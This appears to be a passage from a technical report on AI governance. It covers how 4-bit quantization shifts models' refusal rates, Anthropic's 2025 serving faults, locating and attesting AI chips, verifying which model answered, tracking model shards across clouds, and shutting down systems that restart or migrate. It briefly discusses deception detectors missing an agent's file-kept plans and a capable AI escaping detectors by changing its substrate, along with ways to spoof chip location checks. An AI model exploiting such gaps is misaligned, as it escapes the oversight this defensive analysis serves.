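Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would do this by replacing the real rounding errors in the weights with random errors of equal size. Across six such versions of each model, the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real error reversed the estimated effect, and doubling the real errors increased it. The effect therefore depends on exactly how the weights were rounded, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently.

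This may explain why the audits disagree. Llama 3.2 3B with GPTQ refused 21 points less often in Kadadekar's test, while in Kaya's test it complied 5 points less often. The two audits also differed in their prompts and in the software used to make the copies. Kaya reports that Kharinaev and colleagues compared 66 quantized models in 2025 and found no method that was consistently the safest. Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, did well in both 2026 papers, but neither gives a reason to expect the same for an untested model.

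All these models are small, and larger ones may tolerate rounding better. Quantization is only one way stored weights can change. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) notes that hardware faults may also be enough to weaken a model's safety behaviour.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Small models on laptops are very different from a commercial service with a large engineering staff. Anthropic requires its models to give equally good answers on every type of chip, but in August and September 2025 three overlapping faults kept them from doing so.

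The first problem was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that engineers had set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in load balancing sent many more to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. The router tended to keep sending a user to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly.

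On 25 August, engineers applied a wrong setting to the TPU servers. The model then sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Replies to English prompts could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The last fault was in the compiler for TPUs. Claude computed the probabilities of the next token in 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's processor works natively in 32 bits, and the compiler converted some of the steps to 32 bits to save time. Two steps that should have identified the same token as the most probable then sometimes identified different ones, and the most probable token dropped out of the selection. Anthropic had worked around this since December 2024. In late August its engineers fixed what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug. A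 fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results on TPUs, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed that this problem affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had also affected some requests to two other models.

Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations and releases them to a small group first, but its tests missed all three faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still score well on a benchmark. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. Because the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, users' complaints didn't point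 to a single cause.

The 16% figure applies to the routing error, which had nothing to do with the type of chip. Anthropic published no such figure for the two TPU faults. It reported poor answers but no unsafe ones. Still, the case shows that unchanged weights can behave differently on one type of chip for days or weeks before a well-staffed operator finds out why. But complaints alone don't show that the hardware is at fault. When users reported worse answers again in 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to changes in Claude Code and related products, and found that the servers running the model were unaffected.

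Anthropic has since replaced the fast method with an exact one, added tests for unexpected characters, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that handle users' requests.

### Are safety findings tied to the substrate?

Matt Farr and colleagues argue that problems like these are examples of something more general. Their paper, *MoSSAIC* ("Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities"), is about the substrate. They use that word for hardware and low-level software, and also for the model's architecture, the number format of its weights and the tools around an agent. The AI alignment conference ILIAD accepted the paper, according to Groundless, the research group that presents it.

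Farr and colleagues mainly criticize research that looks inside a model for structures that cause bad behaviour, such as signs of deception. They think this research assumes that the structures stay much the same as AI systems change, and that researchers can reliably predict behaviour from them. They argue that both assumptions are doubtful because every finding about a model also depends on layers beneath it that researchers take for granted. Operators routinely change these layers, for example by quantizing the weights, and nobody checks whether the safety finding still applies.

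Farr and colleagues give the example of a standard experiment in which researchers disable part of a model to find out what it does. Many models contain a step that rescales the numbers in each layer. When a part is disabled, this step amplifies the remaining parts, which partly make up for the loss, so the disabled part looks less important than it was. In another example, a detector that looks for plans in a model's internal numbers may miss a plan that an agent keeps in a file of notes. They also worry that a very capable AI could change its own substrate to escape such detectors, but this is speculation about future systems.

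They don't think a theory that ignores the substrate would solve the problem, because someone would still have to work out what it implies for each real system. They propose AI tools that would adapt a safety insight to each new substrate, but this is still a research plan.

The work on quantization provides a partial test of their argument. Earlier research found that refusal in several models depends on one direction in their internal numbers, meaning the numbers shift in a characteristic way when the model is about to refuse. Kadadekar found that this direction hardly changed under quantization, even in models that had stopped refusing many requests. Its similarity to the original was above 0.97 in every case, where 1 means identical.

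Predicting behaviour from it worked less well. In Kaya's experiment, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B shifted away from refusal along this direction, as expected. But other altered versions shifted nearly as far without becoming more compliant. This supports Farr and colleagues' second doubt and not their first, although the measure may have been too crude. *Silent Alarm* (2026) proposes a finer measure, which compares layer by layer how a model represents different aspects of danger at 8 and 4 bits.

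The claim that safety findings depend on the hardware therefore holds for some findings but is too strong for others. The table gives a judgement based on the evidence so far.

| Finding about the original | On another chip, same precision | At 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Probably still true | Probably still true |
| It refuses a certain share of harmful requests | Probably still true, but worth a check | Unknown until somebody tests this copy |
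| It gives a particular answer to a particular prompt | May change | Will often change |
| Refusal depends on a particular internal direction | Probably still true | Largely still true |
| An outside filter catches its harmful answers | True only if the filter moves too | True only if the filter moves too, and needs a new test |

The first row is based on the fact that rounding discards information. After rounding, scores on ability tests mostly fell or stayed level, and a model is unlikely to gain a difficult skill from being rounded. For 8-bit copies, the answers are close to those in the middle column.

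### Testing again after a move

Comparing answers one by one would raise too many false alarms. In Kaya's tests with a supplied opening, only 7–35% of the replies from 8-bit copies matched the original word for word, and for 3–10% of the prompts the judge's verdict changed. But about as many changed in one direction as in the other, so the overall rate stayed nearly the same. A useful test therefore compares rates, on the same prompts:

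1. The tester sends the same prompts to the original and the moved model, as token lists, so that both receive exactly the same input. The set should include harmful requests, jailbreak prompts and harmless requests that sound suspicious.
2. One judge labels every reply as complying or refusing, without knowing which model wrote it. People check a sample, especially of pairs with different labels.
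3. The tester counts how many prompts changed in each direction. If the move had no effect, the two counts should be about equal.
4. The tester repeats the comparison with a version that should behave like the original, such as an 8-bit copy, to see how much change is normal.

Kaya tested Llama 3.2 3B and a 4-bit copy of it on 400 jailbreak prompts. The copy refused 54 that the original had complied with, and complied with 13 that the original had refused. The refusal rate therefore rose by (54 − 13) / 400, or about 10 percentage points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tests.

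The number of prompts determines how small a shift the tester can rule out. If n is the number of prompts and d the share whose label changes, the 90% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.645 × √(d / n)

If 400 prompts are used and 10% of them show changes, the margin is 2.6 points, which is enough to detect a shift like the one in Llama. A margin of 1 point requires about 2,700 prompts. Detecting behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would need a different kind of test.

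A quicker check is to measure the probability each model assigns to the same text. This immediately identifies a badly broken copy, as it did for one of Kaya's GPTQ versions, but it can't replace the refusal test. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error to Llama 3.2 3B, the text probabilities hardly changed, yet the model's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 6 percentage points.

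Anthropic's compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, which suggests running these tests on the actual servers, under both light and heavy load. An operator needs to test each combination of weight file, chip type and software version only once, not for every move, as long as the scheduler moves sessions only between combinations that passed.

The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce such a rule. Kaya notes that a third party often makes the 4-bit copy with a single command, and that the people who run it usually check only whether it is still capable.

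## Tracking where a model is running

To find out whether a particular model is running in Malaysia, an official has to learn which AI chips are in the country, what they are running, and whose deployment it is. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the next. A chip can stay in the same rack for years while running hundreds of different models, and a well-known open-weight model could be deployed by anyone who downloaded the weights.

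The evidence is also split among several companies. A chip maker can identify its chips, a cloud company knows who rents them, and usually only the company that runs the model knows which host holds which part of it.

### Locating a chip by its reply time

Most research on locating chips is about smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) pointed out, nobody could determine where a chip was, or who owned it, after export. The leading proposal is to time how long the chip takes to answer a message:

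1. A landmark server, which is a computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. Other landmark servers do the same, and the verifier combines the results.

The random number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. A computer close to the server can't answer in time for a distant chip unless somebody has extracted the chip's key, because it would have to fetch the signature from the chip first.

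Nothing travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

largest possible distance = signal speed × reply time / 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond through air and about 200 km through glass fibre. If a chip replies to a server's message within 10 ms, it must be within 1,500 km of the server, or about 1,000 km if the signal travelled entirely through fibre. A regulator who wants proof should use the larger figure, because the signal may have travelled by radio, which is nearly as fast as light in a vacuum.

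The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther from the server than it is, but can't make a distant chip look near, because the reply can't travel faster than light.

Servers with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips reportedly turned up in Shanghai, and in November 2026 the server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, so a chip there could reply to a landmark server in Singapore in as little as 2 or 3 ms. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a reply from there takes at least 25 ms. The chips would have failed a test that required a reply within 10 ms. But a chip in Bangkok or Jakarta could pass, so a fast reply to one server in Singapore doesn't prove that a chip is in Malaysia.

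### Accuracy, evasion and cost

Cables seldom run straight and routers add delays, so the true distance is usually much shorter than the limit. Engineers get a better estimate by comparing the delays to several landmark servers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a method by Kohls and Diaz that searches for the location that best fits all the measured distances. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University for a best-case accuracy of about 20 miles. Light travels 20 miles and back in about 0.2 ms, and each unexplained millisecond adds 150 km to the estimated distance, so this accuracy requires a nearby server and very steady delays.

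An estimate based on typical internet delays is easier to fool than the limit set by the speed of light. Suppose the verifier has found that a 10 ms reply over the ordinary internet usually means a distance of 500 km. A smuggler who leases a straight private fibre could reply just as fast from 1,000 km away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn of this trick in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The owner can also shift the estimated location by delaying replies to some servers and not others. Neither trick can make a reply arrive faster than light allows, so a careful verifier would use the estimate to find suspicious chips and the physical limit to rule out locations.

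Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an attacker who controls a landmark server can report false times. They suggest registering each chip at a specific location and placing many landmark servers near countries where smuggling is likely. A verifier can also repeat the test, keep the fastest reply, and flag for investigation any chip that is always too slow or never responds. The test can't cover chips in transit or in a warehouse, because they have to be installed and connected first.

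Experts disagree about how ready the method is. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 paper by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, gave location tracking by secure hardware its lowest rating, meaning that no working prototype existed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the timing method highly feasible but not very precise. The papers may have rated different things, since timing can use security features that chips already have. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on NVIDIA's H100.

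The chip industry has been more sceptical in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the location requirements in the proposed US Chip Security Act untested and possibly unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but put nothing in writing. NVIDIA has not confirmed this, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

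Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) also describes the cost as feasible, though not trivial, and concludes that timing combined with physical inspections is the best approach available. CSET's researchers expect this approach to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but think its weaknesses have received too little attention.

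Inspectors can be fooled too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald recount the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector could detect a dummy by asking the powered-on chip to sign a random number, which a dummy can't do. Another option is to order the owner to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy within a day or two. This would add little to normal maintenance. Staff at one supercomputing centre already replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 GPUs a year.

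The timing test needs no access to users' data and gives only a rough distance, though some people object that location tracking opens a back door into the chip. A stronger objection is that a database of chip locations would help states choose which data centres to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states should know where advanced chips are, to keep them from terrorists and smugglers, but it also describes how states might sabotage or even bomb a rival's data centres. Storing only a pass or fail for each chip would reduce this risk, though the server operator could still work out more about where the chips are. CSET recommends that a certified independent organisation run the servers, partly because a chip maker would have a conflict of interest when checking its own customers.

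### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA has its own tool, Fleet Intelligence. The company announced it in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring GPUs, and said that its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* quoted an NVIDIA official as saying the software would use the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers to give a rough location.

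NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool became generally available in May 2026. On 30 November, NVIDIA said it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool, so that they can show US officials which chips they have and where. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no starting date and didn't explain how it would verify locations.

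It is unclear whether the current version measures reply times. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it does, but NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, which lists what the software collects from each machine, doesn't mention them. NVIDIA's servers could still measure reply times without the software on the customer's machine recording them.

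The items on the list are weaker evidence of location. The software collects the machine's public internet address, which shows where its traffic enters the internet, and a relay can change that. It also groups machines by "compute zone", which the customer enters when installing the software, according to NVIDIA's *Inventory* documentation. A machine in Shanghai would therefore be listed under Kuala Lumpur if the customer typed "Kuala Lumpur".

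The tool also works only if the customer cooperates. TechCrunch, as quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily, reported that the tool doesn't give NVIDIA data directly and can't find smuggled chips by itself. This seems to conflict with NVIDIA's description, in which the software sends data to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. Both accounts can be true if NVIDIA stores the data but only the customer can open its inventory. Either way, a smuggler will not install the software. The tool's main use is to let honest companies prove they still have their chips, which narrows the search to the chips nobody has accounted for.

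### Proving what a chip has loaded

Locating a chip doesn't show what it is running. For this, engineers use attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about itself and its software. Fleet Intelligence does it in these steps, as NVIDIA describes them:

1. The software on the host asks the GPU for measurements. These are short fingerprints that change if anybody alters even one bit of the GPU's firmware or settings.
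2. The GPU signs the measurements with a key on the chip. A certificate from NVIDIA confirms that the key belongs to a genuine GPU.
3. The host sends the signed measurements to NVIDIA's verification service.
4. The service compares them with reference values that NVIDIA produced when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

The check runs daily or on demand. A pass proves that a genuine NVIDIA chip was running approved firmware at that time. It doesn't prove where the chip was, because the signature doesn't cover the zone the customer typed in. It also doesn't identify the model, since the same firmware runs every model. The tool can run this check only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, so owners of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, get monitoring without attestation.

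Proving which model is loaded requires more steps. The host's processor measures the software that starts first, which includes a loader. The loader computes a fingerprint of the weight file before putting the weights on the GPU, and adds the fingerprint to the signed statement. The verifier then looks up the fingerprint in a list of known models. This works only if the verifier has examined the loader and knows that it can't replace the weights afterwards.

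The fingerprint identifies an exact file, so a 4-bit copy of a model has a different fingerprint from the original, as does a copy with a single changed weight. This is useful for safety testing, because two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently. But somebody who wants to hide a known model only has to change it slightly. The verifier will then see an unknown file, so the method works only if the verifier treats unknown files as suspicious.

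A provider might also attest one server and send users' requests to another. To prevent this, the attested software can create an encryption key pair and put the public key in the statement. Users encrypt their requests with that key, so only the attested software can read them.

The main security objection is that the owner of a machine can tamper with it. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing less than $1,000 sits between a server's processor and its memory and recovers secret keys. An attacker can use these keys to forge statements from Intel's and AMD's secure processors. Chip makers reply that their products aren't meant to resist somebody who has opened the server. That answer is reasonable for a customer who rents from a trusted cloud company and worries about hackers, but it doesn't help a government that suspects the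 owner of the data centre, who can open any server at any time. The government would also need seals, cameras or inspectors.

A permanent key in every chip also raises a privacy objection, because it makes it possible to follow the chip from customer to customer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* includes the question of how to design secure hardware that can't be used for unnecessarily broad surveillance. One answer is for the verification service to pass on only the result and withhold the chip's identity, although the service itself could still follow the chip.

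### Moving an encrypted virtual machine

Live migration works because the hypervisor can read all of a virtual machine's memory. Some customers don't want the hypervisor to have this access, so they use encrypted virtual machines, in which the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. If the hypervisor copied the encrypted pages to another host, the processor there couldn't read them. To allow migration, the source has to share a key with the destination, and it should do so only after checking that the destination is genuine.

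Intel calls its version TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). A move takes five steps:

1. Each of the two hosts runs a small encrypted virtual machine whose only job is to manage migration.
2. The two managers attest to each other. Each checks the other's processor and software against a policy.
3. If both pass, they agree on keys for the transfer.
4. Intel's protected software on the source encrypts the pages with these keys, and the ordinary hypervisor sends them. The virtual machine keeps running, as in any pre-copy migration.
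5. The source halts the virtual machine and issues a start token, without which the destination can't run it. From then on, the source can resume its own copy only if the destination sends back proof that it has given up.

The last step of a migration matters for tracking because it determines whether the original can still run. In the systems for moving sessions, a migration becomes a copy if someone skips deleting the original. With TDX, the hardware prevents the two copies from both running, even if the operator wants them to.

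AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) leaves more to the customer. When a virtual machine starts, its owner can assign it a migration agent, which is also an encrypted virtual machine. The agent decides which hosts are acceptable and should check their attestation before releasing anything, so the protection depends on the agent's code. The migrated machine's signed statement identifies the agent, so the owner can tell who is able to move the machine.

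Neither design restricts where the destination is. The source verifies that the destination's processor is genuine and up to date, but that processor could be in any country. An operator could add a location test to the policy and have the migration managers keep a signed record of every move. The signed record would be better evidence than a hypervisor's log, which its owner can edit.

These protections don't yet extend to a model running on a GPU. NVIDIA's GPUs since the H100 can work with an encrypted virtual machine and attest to it, but both migration designs cover only the CPU's memory and state, while the weights and the KV cache are in the GPU's memory. No public tool seems able to move that memory between two attested GPUs while the model runs. The operator would have to stop the model, move the virtual machine, attest the new GPU and load the weights again.

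Moving sessions is easier because the old instance can check the new one's attestation and send it the token list over an encrypted link. The new instance then rebuilds the cache from the tokens. Operators who need both privacy and live migration will probably move sessions this way.

Encryption also makes tracking harder, because a cloud company that can't read its customers' memory can't see which models they run. With attestation, a customer's machine can prove to the company that it has loaded a particular weight file without revealing any conversations. Fleet Intelligence doesn't currently provide this. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide, Fleet Intelligence's attestation doesn't work on systems in the confidential mode that encrypted virtual machines use, so the owners of those virtual machines have to arrange separate checks.

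### Recomputing a sample of the answers

A verifier can also test which model produced an answer, without relying on secure hardware:

1. The provider stores every prompt and answer, and gives the verifier a fingerprint of the whole log so that it can't change the log later.
2. The verifier picks some answers at random.
3. The verifier runs the declared model on each prompt and answer together, and calculates how likely the model was to choose each token.
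4. If the tokens fit the declared model too badly, the verifier flags the answer.

This is much cheaper than writing the answers again, because the verifier can process all the tokens in parallel, as with a prompt.

The verifier has to accept small differences, since even an unchanged model can answer the same prompt in different ways. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) handles this by fixing the randomness. Software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, using a number called a seed. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, an honest provider will mostly pick the same tokens as the verifier, and where their picks differ, the two tokens should be nearly tied. The paper reports telling a 4-bit copy from the original with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens, which means that if a verifier scored one honest and one 4-bit sample, the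 4-bit one would look worse more than 99.9% of the time. Smaller changes, such as rounding to 8 bits, should take more text to detect.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider also sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal numbers. It takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 KB for a 1,000-token answer. The fingerprint allows for differences between GPU types. The paper reports no false positives or false negatives in tests for a changed model, prompt or precision. This suggests a low error rate, though a finite test can't show that the rate is zero.

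How many answers the verifier has to check depends on how often the provider cheats. If a share f of the answers come from another model and the test always detects them, the chance of catching at least one in n checks is

chance = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of answers from another model | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A very large service needs no more checks than a small one, but false alarms limit what the checks can detect. If the test also flags 0.1% of honest answers, then 2,995 checks of a provider that cheats 0.1% of the time will produce about three real detections and three false ones. The verifier needs a false-alarm rate well below the rate of cheating it hopes to find.

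Recomputing the answers in the log shows which model wrote them, but not where it ran. A provider could also leave some sessions out of the log. Comparing the log with the chips' activity is one way to notice this. Fleet Intelligence records each GPU's energy use and how busy its arithmetic units are, so the provider would need to explain a log with few answers from a GPU that was busy all night.

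The privacy objection is serious because the verifier reads users' conversations. The developer also has to let the verifier use the weights, which may be its most valuable secret. Both problems shrink if the check runs on a machine inside the provider's data centre, using software both sides have inspected, and only the result leaves the site. The verifier can also pose as a customer and check only the answers to its own prompts. This protects other users' privacy, but a provider that recognises the test prompts could answer them with the right model and use a cheaper one for everyone else.

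### Connecting hosts to a deployment

Three kinds of record can connect a host to the deployment it serves, and each leaves something out.

The operator's orchestrator keeps the most detailed records. Its logs show which program ran on which host and when each one started and stopped. But Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator, deletes its record of these events after an hour by default, so an operator who wants to keep it has to arrange that in advance. The log identifies a program by the name somebody gave it, so a program called "test-7" could be running any model. The log also covers only the machines under that orchestrator, and the operator can edit it.

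Cloud companies' billing records show which account rented which kind of machine, where, and for how long. These are harder for the operator to falsify than its own records because another company keeps them. But they don't show which model ran, and the customer may be renting the machine out to somebody else. TecnoAndroid points out that knowing where a chip is doesn't show who uses it, because a company can rent chips abroad without importing any. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer, and rate these as moderately effective and fairly invasive.

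The main objection to sharing customer records is that they reveal business secrets, such as how much computing power a company has bought. Supporters can reply that the cloud company already has this information. It could keep the records itself and hand over only those that match a specific request.

The third kind of record doesn't exist on any large scale yet. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each running AI system, down to a single chat session. Anybody dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up information such as safety certificates or past incidents. The paper mentions that an investigator may not know whom to investigate, and that it may be unclear whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Both problems also arise when systems move.

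An identifier of this kind isn't tied to a host, so it stays with the session when the session moves. An official can use it to find out whom to call, but not where the system is running, unless the company that issued it can look up the host. It would also suit agents that switch models in the middle of a task, because the identifier could stay the same while details such as the model's name change.

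Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified where a system can have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people. Requiring identifiers in these cases may also limit a thief who runs stolen weights without one, because a bank could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks an identifier. The thief could still use the model for anything that doesn't require one.

Another objection is that someone could copy an honest agent's identifier. Requiring a signature with a secret key stops outsiders who have only seen the identifier, but not someone who has copied the agent's credentials along with its files. Identifiers could also help companies track users across the internet. If an agent shows the same identifier to a shop, an employer and a doctor, all three can combine what they know about the user. Showing each service a different identifier prevents this, as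 long as the company that issues the identifiers keeps the connection between them secret unless the law requires it to be revealed.

### One shard moves between two clouds

Suppose a company splits the 80 layers of Llama-3-70B into four shards of 20 layers and runs each shard on its own host. Shards 1 and 2 are in Cloud A in Frankfurt, and shards 3 and 4 are in Cloud B in Paris. Each cloud has its own orchestrator. Cloud A needs one of its hosts back, so the company moves shard 2, which holds layers 21 to 40, to a third host in Cloud B.

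The new host loads 35 GB of weights, which takes 28 seconds at 10 Gb/s. It then takes over from the old host, which deletes its copy.

| Record | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location tests | Two of the chips near Frankfurt, two near Paris | The same, since no chip has moved |
| Firmware attestation | Genuine chips, approved firmware | The same |
| Recomputed answers | They fit Llama-3-70B | The same |
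| Cloud A's customer record | The company rents two hosts | It rents one |
| Cloud B's customer record | The company rents two hosts | It rents three |
| Orchestrator log in Cloud A | Two programs running | One has ended |
| Orchestrator log in Cloud B | Two programs running | A third has started |
| System identifier | Names the company and the model | The same |

None of these records shows that a quarter of a model has moved from Germany to France. The customer records and orchestrator logs each contain half of the move, and nothing connects the two halves. Cloud A's record would look the same if the company had shut down a test, and Cloud B's would look the same if the company had started one.

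Traffic between the clouds doesn't help track the model either. Before the move, each token's data crosses from Frankfurt to Paris after layer 40, and afterwards it crosses after layer 20. Every layer's output is the same size, so about 16 KB per token crosses the border in both cases. The only unusual traffic is the 35 GB of weights that arrives in Paris, and Cloud A doesn't see it if the new host downloads the weights from a public site.

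To connect the two halves, the companies would need a joint record with an entry for each shard:

| What the entry contains | Who can confirm it |
| --- | --- |
| Identifier of the deployment and the company responsible | The company |
| Which layers the host holds, with a fingerprint of their weights | An attested loader on the host |
| Identity of the chip | The chip's signed statement |
| Result and time of the last location test | Whoever runs the landmark servers |
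| Account that rents the host | The cloud company |
| Start and end times, and which entry this one replaces | The company, with both orchestrator logs as a check |

The last line identifies the ending in Frankfurt and the start in Paris as parts of one move. The record also has to allow for an overlap. The old host keeps working while the new one loads, so a four-shard model has five shards for half a minute or more. If the company never closes the old entry, an auditor should ask whether the old copy still exists. Even a closed entry is weak evidence that the copy was deleted, since the weights may remain on the old host's disk.

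A daily location test is often enough for chips, because they move by truck. But a shard can arrive, run for an hour and leave between two daily checks, so the joint record needs an entry each time a shard starts or stops. The record can't reasonably include every session, because sessions move so often that it would become enormous and full of private information. The company can keep the session logs itself and link them to the joint record through the deployment's identifier.

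A joint record would be useful to a thief or a saboteur because it would list every machine that holds part of a model. It would also show competitors how much hardware a company uses. The parties could reduce both risks by leaving each part of the record where it is now and agreeing only on the identifiers. An investigator with legal authority could then ask each cloud provider for the entries with a given identifier and combine them. This takes longer than searching one database, and the shard may move again in the meantime, so each provider would have to keep its entries for some time after a host stops working.

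## Stopping a system whose operator controls the machines

A company that runs a model on its own or rented machines can end programs, cut network connections, revoke passwords and switch off hosts. But engineers design these systems to keep working when a host crashes or a cable breaks, and the recovery software reacts to a deliberate stop as it would to one of these failures.

### Instances that restart

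Suppose an operator has set its orchestrator to keep ten instances of a model running, and a staff member kills one. The orchestrator starts another, as it would after a crash. If staff kill one instance a minute and each replacement takes 84 seconds to load its weights, as LLaMA-2-70B did with standard software, then on average 1.4 instances are missing and the service keeps 86% of its capacity.

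To stop the model, the operator has to set the declared number of instances to zero. The orchestrator then ends the running instances. By default, Kubernetes gives each program 30 seconds to finish before killing it.

The declared number of instances may be stored in more than one place. Many companies keep it in a configuration file, which a separate program copies into the orchestrator every few minutes. If staff change the number only in the orchestrator, that program restores the old one on its next run. A company with several data centres may also have software that starts extra instances in one region when another fails. Staff have to change the file and pause this software before they end any instances.

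### Systems that are in the middle of a move

A search can miss a session that is moving. Suppose staff check host A while the session is on host B, and it moves to A before they check B. They conclude that it has ended, although it is still running. To avoid this, the operator can pause all migration before the search. It can also put the session's identifier on a list of stopped sessions that every host must check before accepting a session.

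A network failure during a move can also make it unclear how many copies of the program are running. After halting its copy and sending the last data, the old host waits for the new host to confirm that the program has started. If no confirmation arrives, the last data may never have reached the new host, or the new host may have started the program and only the confirmation was lost. The old host has no record of which happened. If it resumes its copy, two copies may be running, but if it doesn't, there may be none.

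Extra confirmations don't help, because if the new host has to wait for a reply to its confirmation, that reply can get lost too, leaving the new host with the same problem. Engineers therefore have to choose between risking no live copy and risking two. Intel's design for encrypted virtual machines risks having none, since the old host may resume only with proof that the new one has given up. That is sensible for an agent that makes payments. For an ordinary chat, a duplicate answer does little harm, so a company may prefer to risk two copies.

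Two copies of a program can also end up running when nobody is moving it. If a host loses its connection, Kubernetes waits about five minutes by default, then starts replacements for the host's programs on other machines. The old programs keep running because the command to stop them can't reach the disconnected host. The orchestrator may then count ten working instances when there are eleven.

### Leases and numbered permissions

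Distributed computing, the study of programs that run on many machines, has a standard remedy for hosts that are out of reach. A lease is a permission to run that lapses unless the host renews it with a central service. If the renewals fail, the host must stop the program when the lease runs out. At worst the connection fails just after a renewal, so

longest time until the host stops = L + e

where L is the length of the lease and e is the largest difference between the clocks of the host and the service. With a 30-second lease and clocks that agree to within half a second, a host stops at most 30.5 seconds after losing contact. The service can then start a replacement without risking two live copies.

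An operator can use the same mechanism to stop a host deliberately by refusing to renew its lease. A host that asks to renew every 10 seconds gets the refusal within 10 seconds if it is still connected, and otherwise stops when its lease runs out.

Short leases stop programs faster but make the whole system depend on the central service. If that service is down for more than 30 seconds, every host in the example stops. Operators usually spread the service over several machines so that the failure of one can't stop every host.

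A lease also fails if the program pauses at the wrong moment. The program checks its lease, and then the hypervisor halts the virtual machine for a few seconds to migrate it. By the time the program resumes, the lease has lapsed, but the program has already passed the check and carries out its next action. Numbered permissions, which engineers call fencing tokens, protect stored data in this situation. For an agent with a log, they work like this:

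1. The lease service gives harness A permission number 33.
2. Harness A pauses, and its lease lapses.
3. The service tells the storage system that holds the log to refuse any number below 34, then gives number 34 to a new harness, B.
4. Harness A resumes and tries to write to the log with number 33. The storage system refuses.

To stop the agent altogether, the service can raise the minimum to 35 and give that number to nobody. Neither harness can then write to the log.

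Neither this nor a lock on the log stops harness A from using its credentials elsewhere, for example to send an email. The outdated copy also keeps using a GPU until its lease check or a staff member stops it. An operator therefore needs leases to limit how long an old copy runs, and numbers to keep it from damaging the records in the meantime.

### Switching off some of the hosts of a divided model

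Suppose a model is divided into n shards, each shard has r replicas (identical copies) on separate hosts, and each host has a probability q of being off. All replicas of a given shard are off with probability q^r, so at least one is left with probability 1 − q^r. A complete copy of the model needs this for every shard:

chance that a complete copy survives = (1 − q^r)^n

The table gives the results for ten shards.

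| Replicas of each shard | Half of hosts off | Three quarters off | 90% off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
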